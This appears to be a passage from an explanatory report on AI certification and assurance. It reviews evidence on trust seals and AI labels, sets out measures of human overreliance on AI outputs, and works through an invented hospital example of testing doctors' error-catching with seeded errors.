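TRUSTe's best argument is that it made applicants change. A seal could improve the sites that seek it even if they remain worse than average, and Edelman's comparison can't show how these sites would have behaved without the seal. But a visitor deciding whether to type in her email address needs to know how the site behaves now. The 12% rejection rate doesn't help her, because it doesn't show whether the rejected sites were worse than the accepted ones.

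The objection to SiteAdvisor's data is weaker, because wrong ratings could explain the gap only if they were more common among sites with the seal. Edelman was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, a conflict of interest that he disclosed. SiteAdvisor also tested for things that TRUSTe's rules did not restrict, such as how much email a site sent, so a site could follow all the rules and still send its users hundreds of messages a week. In 2014 TRUSTe settled US Federal Trade Commission charges that it had deceived consumers through its seal program.

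BBBOnLine was stricter, requiring applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and follow about three dozen privacy rules. The figures suggest, but don't prove, that this worked. If BBBOnLine's members had been no better than other sites, we would expect about seven of them to be untrustworthy, but there would still be about a 7% chance of finding three or fewer. Edelman writes that the result also held for complex sites, but his table gives a negative estimate for them.

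Strictness also limited the seal's reach. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy certificates, had a backlog of applications, and later closed the program to new applicants. Its reliability seal involved less scrutiny and had about 50,000 members, who were somewhat less trustworthy than members of the privacy program.

Edelman suggests that TRUSTe's seal survived because some users were slow to learn that it was worthless. TRUSTe's founding members were reputable companies, and later members could benefit from the reputation those companies had given the seal. None of its 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's data, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 members in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. (The last figure is lower than 5.4% because it includes less popular sites.) Edelman judged past members by their recent behaviour, so the trend is approximate. It still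 gives buyers a reason to ask how an AI certifier's latest clients perform, even if its first clients were excellent.

Similar doubts have arisen about certificates that software companies show their business customers. In 2026 the compliance company Delve faced allegations, which it denied, that it had produced near-identical security reports. Assessors use templates and many small software firms run on the same cloud services, so similar wording doesn't prove that nobody did the checks. But if a report would read the same whatever the assessor found, it meets Edelman's definition of a worthless signal. A buyer can look for details that ought to differ between companies, such as the tests performed, the dates, and the faults found.

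### What does the certificate cover?

Even a strict assessor can vouch only for what she examined. The best-known certificate in AI governance is for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. It sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, but does not set a maximum error rate for any product. The management system is the organisation's policies and procedures for developing or using AI, including how it assesses risks, assigns responsibility and corrects problems.

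The table compares this certificate with three other kinds of assurance and gives conclusions that a user might wrongly draw.

| Subject of the certificate | What the assessor checks | What a user might infer | What the user still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| A management process (ISO/IEC 42001) | Whether the organisation has suitable procedures and follows them | Its AI tools are accurate | The error rate of any particular tool |
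| An auditor | Competence and professional conduct | Any tool this auditor approves is good | How often the auditor passes bad tools |
| A product | Whether one version met stated requirements | It will work equally well here | Its error rate on local cases and after updates |
| A mathematical property | Whether the property holds for every permitted input | The system is always right | Whether other errors remain |

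Suppose a company's diagnostic tool misses 12% of tumours. The company could record the problem, put a manager in charge of it, warn its customers and review it every year. It might then deserve its certificate for good management even though the tool still missed 12% of tumours. Good management probably improves products over time, because a company that looks for faults is more likely to fix them. But a hospital would need test results to know whether the tool had improved.

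Certifying auditors, which the UK government has chosen to do first, leaves a similar gap unless buyers also see what the auditors found.

Product certificates come closest to what a hospital needs, but the terms they use can be misleading. The Digital Trust Label, a Swiss seal for digital services, has 35 criteria in four groups, one of which is called reliability. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) explain in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* that this group includes a duty to safeguard the continuity of the service. A chatbot that is always available could meet that requirement even if its answers were often wrong. The label is valid for three years and requires two audits, but the provider might replace the underlying model more than once in that time.

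Formal verification offers more certainty about a narrower claim. Engineers express a requirement as a logical formula and use software to prove that the system meets it for every possible input, or find an input for which it doesn't. For example, they might prove that an automated investment adviser always recommends low-risk investments to cautious customers. The proof would rule out one kind of failure completely, which testing can't do, but it would not show that the investments were any good.

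Many people don't look into these differences. *Public attitudes towards AI assurance*, research by Thinks Strategy and Insight published by the UK government, found that knowing a product was certified was enough for most participants to trust it, though they wanted the certifier to be independent and expert. Research on online shopping in the 1990s found a similar problem with the WebTrust seal, which covered a seller's business and security practices but raised shoppers' expectations of the products.

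Responsible AI Institute's *Global group of experts advises on concrete steps* reports that an international working group called for tools that would let certificates cover more than an organisation's AI management system. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *AI Certification Working Group Report 2024* (2024) lists basic work that remained, such as agreeing on a first set of internationally recognised documents and clarifying which frameworks assessors can use.

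### Do labels make people trust AI more?

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether certificates raise trust. Scharowski and colleagues surveyed 302 people, chosen to match the population, about the Digital Trust Label in six imagined uses of AI. Three had low stakes (recommending music, planning routes and comparing prices) and three had high stakes (medical diagnosis, hiring and loan approval). The label raised people's trust in the AI and their willingness to use it at both levels of stakes, and the effect was larger when the stakes were high.

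The label's larger effect in high-stakes cases is a concern, because a patient probably cares most about whether a diagnostic tool is right, and most of the label's criteria cover security and data protection. In interviews with 12 people, Scharowski and colleagues found that labels could ease worries about privacy but that worries about an AI's performance were harder to address. The same people also judged AI with and without the label, which may have made them pay more attention to it than they would in ordinary life.

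*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally made no difference to trust, except that people who trusted the institution issuing the seal trusted the AI more. Participants understood seals for formal verification the least but wanted verification the most.

Other research suggests that the issuer matters. *Enhancing Perceived Fairness of AI-Based Personnel Selection Procedures*, an experiment with 180 people, found that the effect of certifying AI for job interviews depended on how trustworthy people thought the label was. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025), based on interviews with 16 people, most of whom worked with AI, found that the labelling authority's credibility mattered, though people disagreed about whether companies could certify themselves. One described a sample label as "very consumer-friendly,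 if what it says is true". *Why So Skeptical?*, an experiment with 757 people, found that scepticism about web seals also increased mistrust of the provider displaying the seal.

The wording of a label seems to matter less. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2024), 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI" and then considered three scenarios in which AI helped someone plan a route, park or steer. The word made no detectable difference to how much people blamed the AI or how confident they would feel using it. In a later questionnaire, people who had read about "trustworthy" AI thought it would be easier to use and more benevolent. These were two of eight questions, so the differences may be due to chance. Nobody saw a certificate, and there was no group without a label, so the study can't show whether labelling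 AI raises trust.

### A certificate, a proof and €100,000

Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and to decide how much of it to entrust to an investment adviser. One group was told nothing about the quality of its robot adviser. A second group had a robot adviser that TÜV, a well-known German testing organisation, had supposedly certified, and a third had one whose correct functioning had supposedly been proved mathematically. A fourth group had a certified human adviser.

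| Adviser | Trust (scale of 1 to 5) | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, no quality information | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| Robot, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| Robot, mathematically verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Neither trust nor investment differed significantly between the three robots. The paper's title asks whether verification might be "decisive for investment behavior", and Tausch and colleagues point to the €15,000 difference in medians as a hint that it is. This is weak evidence because many people chose round sums such as €50,000 or €80,000, so a few different choices could move the median a long way. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that verification could plausibly have had any effect from lowering investment by about €3,000 to raising it by about €12,000.

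Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. Its abstract lists the amount people had to invest as €10,000, which can't be right because it also lists a median investment of €65,000. The description of the experiment has the correct amount, €100,000. The discussion gives the average increase in investment with the verified robot as about €2,000, but this matches only the comparison with the certified robot. Compared with the robot without quality information, the increase was about €4,300.

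The certificate may have had no effect because people understood it correctly. The text about the certified robot said that it met the necessary standards and followed appropriate processes, but that this did not ensure that it worked correctly. A reader who took this seriously had little reason to invest more. The result for the verified robot is harder to explain, because its text said that the proof guaranteed correct functioning. Participants may not have understood what such a proof means, and because the money was imaginary, they had little reason to think about it.

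Verification did make people feel that they understood the adviser better. They rated their understanding at 3.30 on a scale of 1 to 5, compared with 2.95 for people who had no information about its quality. They had learned that a proof existed, but little about how the adviser chose investments.

Investment results had a much larger effect than either kind of assurance, though a single result may be a worse guide to quality than a good certificate. Tausch and colleagues then told half of the participants that their adviser had gained 10% a year over five years, and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. On a scale of 1 to 7, people rated the successful adviser's dependability at 4.91 and the unsuccessful one's at 3.42, even though the researchers had told them that market conditions were partly responsible for the results.

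### From trust to reliance

None of these experiments gave people outputs to accept or reject, so they can't show whether a certificate leads users to accept more errors. A newer experiment did give people outputs to judge. According to OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, an AI consultancy's summary of the research, 644 people used an AI to identify bacterial infestations. Before they started, people with a certified system trusted it more than people with an uncertified one (3.53 compared with 3.19) and were less vigilant (3.67 compared with 3.87). After they had used the system, their trust depended far more on its reliability than on the certificate. People whose certified system performed badly were especially disappointed.

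The summary also reports that certification helped people follow correct advice more often, particularly from the unreliable system. It gives no matching figure for wrong advice, so we can't tell whether the certificate helped people distinguish correct advice from wrong advice or just made them agree more often. The fall in vigilance is concerning in work where users rarely learn that an output was wrong, because they would have little chance to correct their first impression.

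A certificate that gives an accuracy figure might do better than a simple seal. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people made decisions, such as whether a hotel review was fake, and could hand each decision to one of ten AI systems. The researchers varied how many of the systems were poor and whether people saw nothing about the systems' quality, an accuracy score, or both an accuracy score and a data quality score.

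Showing people only a system's accuracy helped them avoid poor systems, even though a poor system could still have a good accuracy score. The benefit was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems, but it shrank when poor systems were most common. People chose better systems, which is what a useful certificate should achieve. They did not hand over more decisions than before, so a program that measured its success by adoption would have recorded no improvement.

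Even with full information, people underused good systems. Those who saw both scores avoided the poor systems but handed over only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. They earned about 20% less than if they had handed over every decision. Erlei and colleagues suggest that risk aversion may be one reason. An accurate certificate may therefore not be enough to persuade people to use a good tool.

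### What made certificates track quality in other industries?

Ratings work better when bad providers can't opt out. Erlei and colleagues review research on food labels that found makers of healthier products tended to disclose nutritional information voluntarily, while makers of less healthy ones often did not. Compulsory labels revealed the information those makers had withheld and changed what people bought. Similarly, once customers could easily see restaurants' hygiene grades, restaurants improved their practices and customers moved to those with better grades.

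Voluntary AI labels are likely to have the same weakness as voluntary food labels, which is that makers of bad products can leave them off. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 people fictional smart fridges and voice assistants with traffic-light labels for low, medium or high trustworthiness. People trusted products with higher grades more and were more inclined to use them. But they rated unlabelled products about the same as those with a medium grade, so if labels were voluntary, the maker of a bad product could do better with no label than with a low grade. Pfeuffer also notes that when a label only shows that a product has passed, people can't tell whether an unlabelled product failed or was never assessed.

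It also helps if companies don't choose and pay their own auditors. The economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues tested this in a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, factories hired their auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The researchers made all these changes at once, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered most, but an AI certification program could copy all of them.

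Certifiers need to lose something when they are wrong. Edelman proposed making them liable for negligent certificates and having regulators publish complaints about certified companies, as the US Department of Transportation does for airlines. Liability would make certificates more expensive and might discourage cautious assessors from offering them. Publishing complaints is cheaper but works only for faults that users can notice, and a patient is much more likely to notice junk mail than a tumour that her hospital's software missed.

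Even compulsory, public ratings can mislead if those being rated can influence which cases count. When American health authorities published report cards on medical providers, some providers responded by avoiding patients who were likely to do badly. An AI company could similarly submit its tool for testing on clear scans from healthy-looking patients. To prevent this, the assessor would have to choose the test cases, include difficult ones in realistic numbers, and keep all the cases secret from the company until the test.

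## Which measurements show reliance rising faster than reliability?

A hospital can use realistic, secret test cases to measure how often a tool is wrong, but not how often its doctors notice. Reliance rises faster than reliability when the share of the tool's errors that doctors accept grows by a larger factor than the tool's error rate shrinks, so the hospital needs to measure both on the same kind of work at two points in time. Most organisations collect other figures that are easier to get, and these can all improve while doctors catch fewer of the tool's errors.

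In an invented example, a doctor reads 200 scans. For each one, she answers a yes-or-no question, sees an AI tool's answer and then gives her final answer. The hospital then redesigns the screen, and she reads another 200 scans of the same kind. The tool is right on 160 scans both times. The table shows how many of her final answers matched the tool's.

| Tool's answer | Doctor's first answer | Scans | Final answer matches tool, old screen | Final answer matches tool, new screen |
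|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 112 | 112 | 112 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 24 | 36 |
| Wrong | Right | 28 | 7 | 14 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 12 | 12 | 12 |

With the new screen, she accepts 26 of the tool's 40 errors instead of 19.

### Usage figures and questionnaires

Adoption figures would not change here, because the doctor used the tool for 200 scans each time. A hospital needs these figures to work out the total number of accepted errors, but they don't measure what doctors do with the output.

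Questionnaires are more informative because trust influences reliance, but the link is loose. Sun found a correlation of 0.425 between how far people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations, so stated reliance accounted for only about 18% of the variance in behaviour. People who made more use of the underlying evidence tended to report relying on the system less, while those who made more use of its explanations tended to report relying on it more. A program that aimed for high questionnaire scores might therefore favour users who read the AI's explanations over users who check the evidence.

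### Agreement, switching and accuracy

The agreement rate is the share of all final answers that match the tool's. In the example, it rises from 77.5% to 87%. Much of this agreement does not come from reliance, because the doctor's first answers already matched the tool's on 124 of the 200 scans (62%).

The switching rate leaves those scans out:

switching rate = answers changed to match the tool's / first answers that differed from the tool's

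It rises from 31 of 76 (41%) to 50 of 76 (66%). If the answers are numbers, researchers can use the weight of advice instead:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

If a doctor first estimates a growth at 10 mm, then sees the tool's estimate of 20 mm and settles on 14 mm, the doctor has given the advice a weight of 0.4.

None of these measures accounts for whether the tool was right. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) analysed over 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians across four medical studies in *Under what influence*. Clinicians agreed with the AI up to 81% of the time, but its effect on the quality of their decisions varied widely. In the MRI study, the odds that clinicians kept a wrong answer despite correct advice were about seven times the odds that they corrected it. A high agreement rate can therefore hide underreliance as well as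 overreliance.

Accuracy depends on who was right, but it combines gains from good advice with losses from bad advice. The doctor's accuracy rises from 78.5% to 81% because, with the new screen, she accepts 12 more correct answers and only seven more wrong ones. Mishra and colleagues used final accuracy as their main measure in the used-car experiment and called it "appropriate reliance". By that measure, reliance became more appropriate even as people caught fewer of the AI's errors. Their more detailed analysis shows that, between the plainest and richest displays, the share of errors caught fell by 0.88 points for every point by which correct acceptance rose. It would have fallen by one point if people had simply agreed with the AI more often, whether or not it was right.

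Organisations can also count incidents of overreliance. Ibrahim and colleagues searched 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database and counted a case only if three language models all labelled it as overreliance. The number of cases grew as AI spread, and their share of all reported incidents did not fall. A rising count may therefore reflect wider use rather than less checking. The count also leaves out errors that users accepted and nobody noticed.

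### Relative reliance on the AI and on oneself

Measuring correct and wrong acceptance separately shows the effects that accuracy combines. In the example, correct acceptance rises from 85% to 92.5%, and wrong acceptance rises from 47.5% to 65%. But wrong acceptance includes the 12 scans on which the doctor had already made the same mistake as the tool, so the tool did not lead her to abandon a right answer on those scans.

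Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures that count only the cases in which the person and the AI first disagree:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers that met right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept after wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice

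A perfect user would score 100% on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. In the example, the new screen raises the doctor's relative AI reliance from 50% (24 of 48) to 75% (36 of 48) but lowers relative self-reliance from 75% (21 of 28) to 50% (14 of 28). The doctor now accepts good advice more often, but also accepts bad advice more often.

Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the AI confirms a person's first answer, because nobody can tell whether the person then relied on the AI or on their own judgment. This is reasonable for measuring persuasion, but it misses one kind of harm. If a doctor and a tool both miss a tumour, the tool's agreement may stop the doctor from taking a second look. Relative self-reliance does not count that error, although wrong acceptance does.

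The researchers tested their measures on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person classified 16 reviews, saw the AI's verdict on each one and could then change their answer. The AI was normally about 86% accurate, but the researchers chose reviews so that half its verdicts were wrong. Some people also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced the AI.

| Measure | Verdict only | With highlighted words |
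|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Trust (scale of 1 to 7) | 4.45 | 4.40 |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

Highlighting made people more willing to take correct advice but had no detectable effect on their resistance to wrong advice. The improvement was only just statistically significant, and a trust survey would have missed it.

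People who saw only the AI's verdict were reluctant to switch, whether the AI was right or wrong. They kept a correct first answer 71.9% of the time when the AI was wrong, and a wrong first answer 70.4% of the time when the AI was right. Schemmer and colleagues take the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but the 70.4% weakens that reading. With highlighting, the two figures were 69.5% and 61.1%, which is slightly better evidence that people could tell good advice from bad.

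Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate when the person and the AI together are more accurate than either alone. This standard depends heavily on the choice of cases. People who saw the highlighting were right 56.3% of the time, more often than in their own first answers and more often than the AI, which was right half the time. If they had responded the same way to ordinary reviews, and their mistakes had been unrelated to the AI's, they would have been right about 67% of the time, far below the AI's 86%.

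A single score would also hide trade-offs between the two kinds of reliance. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that only identified important features, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation.

### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory offers a way to tell whether people have become better judges or just more willing to accept. It assumes that each output gives the user an impression of how likely it is to be right, and that she accepts the output if this impression is strong enough. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between her average impressions of correct and wrong outputs. Response bias, written c, is how strong an impression she requires before she accepts. If a is correct acceptance and w is wrong acceptance,

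d′ = z(a) − z(w)

c = −½ [z(a) + z(w)]

The function z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A user who can't tell right answers from wrong ones has a d′ of 0. A negative c means the user leans towards accepting answers.

For the plainest display in the used-car experiment, correct acceptance of 67.8% gives a z of 0.462, and wrong acceptance of 56.2% gives 0.156. The difference is a sensitivity of about 0.31, and the average with its sign reversed is a bias of about −0.31. Applying the same formulas to all four displays gives these results:

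| Display | Sensitivity (d′) | Bias (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 0.31 | −0.31 |
| With separate verdicts | 0.23 | −0.47 |
| With an explanation | 0.32 | −0.42 |
| With both | 0.38 | −0.56 |

Sensitivity hardly changed between the plainest display (d′ = 0.31) and the richest (d′ = 0.38). If people had to pick the correct verdict from a pair with one correct and one wrong, those values imply they would succeed about 59% and 61% of the time. A rough calculation that treats all the decisions as independent puts the change in sensitivity anywhere from −0.20 to +0.34. The shift in bias is much clearer, with a plausible range of −0.39 to −0.12. Reliance therefore rose even though the AI was equally reliable with every display. That was not necessarily a mistake, because these people would have been more accurate if they had accepted every verdict.

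Sensitivity (d′) is a fairer measure than the difference between the two acceptance rates when users accept nearly everything. A user who accepts 98% of correct outputs and 90% of wrong ones has a difference of 8 points and a d′ of 0.77. Another who accepts 54% and 46% has the same difference but a d′ of only 0.20. But z has no finite value at 0% or 100%, so analysts have to adjust the figures for a doctor who accepts every error. This will happen often if each doctor sees only a few errors, which is a good reason to pool results across doctors. The formulas also assume that impressions of correct and wrong outputs vary by the same amount.

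### What users think the model knows

Researchers can also ask users how likely each answer is to be right, which is more informative than asking how much they trust the system. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people for these estimates in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Participants saw a model's answers and explanations, with GPT-3.5 or PaLM2 answering multiple-choice questions and GPT-4o answering trivia questions.

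The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which users normally can't see. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model gave to its chosen option relative to the others. For trivia, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". They defined two gaps:

- The calibration gap is the difference between people's confidence in the model's answers and the model's own confidence.
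- The discrimination gap is the difference between how well people's confidence and the model's confidence separate right answers from wrong ones.

People overestimated the models' accuracy when they saw the ordinary explanations, and longer explanations raised their confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. In a second experiment, the researchers varied the explanations across three lengths and three levels of expressed certainty. Both gaps narrowed when the certainty expressed matched the model's confidence. Better wording can therefore improve users' judgement even when the model is no more accurate.

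The size of the overestimate may not apply to ordinary use. The researchers chose questions from across the range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Even people who judged a model's usual accuracy correctly would have overestimated its accuracy on these questions. All three models are also old now, though the method still works with newer ones. A small calibration gap is reassuring only if the model's own confidence is accurate. If a model is confidently wrong and its users believe it, there is no gap. An assurance program should therefore compare users' confidence with the share of answers that are right, although this comparison wouldn't measure whether users act on what they believe.

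### Reasonable decisions that turn out wrong

Acceptance rates treat every accepted error as a failure of judgement, but some accepted errors were good bets. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, compare users with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case, the user's first answer and the AI's answer, and knows how likely each answer is to be right. They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the user sides with the AI, and split the user's shortfall in two:

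reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / Δ

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / Δ

R is the ideal decision-maker's expected score, and B is the user's actual score. Rₘ is the highest expected score possible for someone who sides with the AI exactly as often as the user did. Δ is R minus the score from always following the AI or always following the user's first answers, whichever is higher. It measures how much a decision-maker could gain by choosing between them case by case.

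Suppose that 40 of the 76 scans on which the doctor and the tool first disagreed were clear and 36 were blurred, and that the tool was right on 36 of the clear scans and 12 of the blurred ones. The ideal decision-maker follows the tool on clear scans and the doctor on blurred ones, and is right on 60. Always following the tool gives 48 right answers, so Δ is 12. With the new screen, the doctor sides with the tool on 50 of the 76 scans and is right on 50 overall. If siding with the tool 50 times, the doctor would do best by following it on all 40 clear scans and ten blurred ones, which gives about 57 right answers.

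The doctor therefore gets ten fewer answers right than the ideal decision-maker. She loses about three because she sides with the tool too often (a reliance loss of 28%) and about seven because she sides with it on the wrong scans (a discrimination loss of 56%). Telling her to trust the tool less would recover at most three of the ten. The ideal decision-maker also gets four clear scans wrong by following the tool, which was the best choice given the information available.

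Guo and colleagues applied the method to earlier experiments. On the law-school questions that Bansal and colleagues used, people followed the AI too often, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of their loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. In Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even an ideal decision-maker could gain little by consulting both, which made the experiment a poor test of whether people and AI can do better together than apart.

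The main weakness is that nobody knows exactly how likely each answer was to be right. When every case is a different text, the simplest estimate treats the ideal decision-maker as if she knew the outcome. This sets the ideal too high, which exaggerates users' losses. Guo and colleagues mainly used this estimate but report that their conclusions held when they grouped similar cases. A hospital would need many past cases to group them this way.

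### How unsettled the field is

In their 2026 review, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Muhammad Raees and Konstantinos Papangelis show that researchers agree little on how to measure appropriate reliance. They screened 729 search results and found only 22 studies that measured it by what people did. Of these, 16 reported accuracy, 13 a measure of overreliance, 10 Schemmer and colleagues' relative AI reliance, and 8 a measure of underreliance. The review left out preprints and studies outside the two databases it searched, so the full number of such studies is higher.

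Researchers define "overreliance" in different ways. The table gives three definitions, any of which would be defensible for the hypothetical doctor with her new screen.

| Definition of overreliance | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the tool's errors that she accepts | 26 of 40 | 65% |
| Share of her right first answers that wrong advice overturns | 14 of 28 | 50% |
| Share of all disagreements in which wrong advice overturns a right answer | 14 of 76 | 18% |

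Raees and Papangelis give the third formula in their appendix. The appendix also inverts the weight-of-advice fraction, so anyone who copied it would score the doctor who settled on 14 mm at 2.5 instead of 0.4. They also describe a framework in which "beneficial over-reliance" means following correct advice after an initial mistake, which Schemmer and colleagues would count as a success. A vendor's claim to have cut overreliance by a third means little unless the vendor states which formula it used.

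Attempts to improve reliance helped in seven studies, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six. Some of this variation may come from differences in measures, tasks and participants. Twenty of the 22 studies tested novices, often on tasks unrelated to their work, and seven used simulated AI.

### When there is no answer key

Schemmer's and Guo's measures require the user's first opinion, which most workplaces never record. Twenty of the 22 studies obtained it by making people answer before they saw the advice. But answering first can change how people respond to advice, so the results may not apply to doctors who see the AI's advice straight away. Hiding the advice in a random sample of cases, as Cusacovich and colleagues did with family doctors, avoids this problem. Comparing those cases with the rest shows how often a group would have made the same mistakes unaided, but not which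 individual decisions the AI changed.

Language model output is often partly right. If an AI drafts a discharge letter with 20 statements, one of which gives the wrong dose, a doctor who corrects the dose and signs the letter has neither accepted nor rejected the whole draft. Evaluators can score each statement instead, and count her as accepting 19 correct statements and rejecting one wrong one. They then have to give the dose more weight than a misspelt street name, and check separately for omissions. Raees and Papangelis say that researchers have hardly explored measures for this kind of work.

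Ibrahim and colleagues point out that overreliance is harder to detect when people ask a language model about life choices, creative work or ethics, which have no clear standard of correctness. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that AI can sway people's moral judgements even when its advice is inconsistent, and that people examine its reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. Researchers can measure this influence by randomly assigning people to advice for or against the same choice. If people's decisions follow the advice, they are relying on it, but the experiment can't show that they rely on it too much. Evaluators can still check the advice for factual errors and contradictions.

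The table sets out what each measure can detect and what it would miss.

| Measure | Failure it can detect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption and usage | People avoiding the tool | Whether they accept its errors |
| Trust and satisfaction questionnaires | Dislike or distrust that may lead to disuse | Changes in behaviour that attitudes don't reflect |
| Agreement and switching rates | Sudden changes in how readily people follow the tool | Whether the tool was right |
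| Final accuracy | Worse decisions overall | Weaker error-catching offset by greater use of correct output |
| Correct and wrong acceptance | Underreliance and overreliance | Whether people would have made the same mistakes alone |
| Relative AI reliance and self-reliance | Good advice ignored, and right answers abandoned | Shared mistakes that the tool confirms |
| Sensitivity and bias | Greater acceptance without better judgement | Which kind of error does more harm |
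| Users' confidence compared with actual accuracy | Overtrust and distrust of particular answers | Whether people act on their beliefs |
| Reliance loss and discrimination loss | Following the tool too often, too rarely or on the wrong cases | Little in principle, but the ideal is hard to estimate |
| Accepted errors per use, tracked over time | Reliance rising faster than reliability | Correct output that people reject |

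## How would an assurance program collect these measurements and act on them?

The following example of an assurance program is invented. Northfield, a group of hospitals, has 80 doctors who use an AI tool to decide whether chest X-rays need further investigation. The vendor offers a new screen that explains each answer, and Northfield wants to test it before giving it to all of the doctors.

### Measuring the starting point

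Northfield first measures reliability. It draws 2,000 of the tool's outputs at random from the past three months and asks two senior radiologists to read each X-ray without seeing what the tool or the first doctor decided. A third radiologist settles disagreements. They find that the tool was right 1,800 times, or 90%, with a margin of error of about 1.3 points. The vendor's test results can't replace this sample, because the vendor may have used clearer images or a different mix of patients.

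Hospital records show what the doctors did with the same outputs. They accepted 1,530 of the 1,800 correct ones (85%) and 112 of the 200 wrong ones (56%), so they accepted 56 errors in every 1,000 uses. They also rejected 270 correct outputs, so Northfield now knows of 382 patients who may have had the wrong decision. It has to contact them before it does anything else.

### How many wrong outputs does the comparison need?

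Northfield gives the new screen to 40 doctors chosen at random, while the other 40 keep the old one. If doctors could volunteer, the keenest might choose the new screen and differ from the rest in other ways. Northfield randomizes by doctor rather than by X-ray because a doctor who learns something from an explanation will remember it on the next case. The same design works for a training course or a certificate.

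Suppose Northfield wants to detect a rise in wrong acceptance from 56% to 65%, about the size of the rise in the used-car experiment. The standard formula for the number of wrong outputs needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.56 and p₂ is 0.65. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size. The result is about 460 per group, or 500 with a small margin. To detect a rise half as large, Northfield would need about 1,900 per group.

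If Northfield waited for the tool to make 500 mistakes in each group, someone would have to check every output to find them. The table assumes that each check takes five minutes.

| Tool's reliability | Outputs to check in both groups | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 4,000 | 333 |
| 90% | 10,000 | 833 |
| 95% | 20,000 | 1,667 |
| 99% | 100,000 | 8,333 |

A more accurate tool makes fewer mistakes, so it takes more outputs to measure whether doctors catch them. The formula also underestimates how many wrong outputs are needed, because it treats every response as independent, while a doctor who accepts one error is more likely to accept the next. If each doctor sees 25 wrong outputs and each doctor's responses are only slightly correlated (0.04), Northfield needs almost twice as many wrong outputs. It therefore plans for 1,000 per group and supplies them itself, as seeded errors.

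### Seeded threats at the airport

Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea to a 1964 discussion by the psychologist Donald Broadbent of people who monitor radar or inspect industrial products. Airports use it under the name threat image projection. The X-ray machine adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag, typically in 1–4% of bags. If the screener presses the alarm button, the machine shows that the threat was fictional, and she checks the bag again without it. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes the American version, in which a missed threat stopped the conveyor belt and brought up an instruction to search the bag.

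The best evidence that such tests measure the ability to detect real threats comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues. They analysed nearly 1.2 million fictional threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, along with 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who caught more fictional threats also did better in the covert tests, with the odds of catching a real item rising by nearly half for each standard deviation increase in performance on the fictional threats.

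But screeners found 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the fictional ones. Northfield can therefore use seeded errors to compare its two screens, but it shouldn't tell patients that doctors catch real errors at the same rate as seeded ones. It can use the 200 real errors in its first sample to check how far apart the two rates are.

Seeded errors are also a poor way to rank individual doctors. Buser and colleagues found that it took about 100 tests per screener before 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people, with the rest due to chance. By the same formula, the share would be about 37% with 25 tests. They recommend a share of at least 80% before a score has consequences for anyone, and reaching that level took 214 tests on average.

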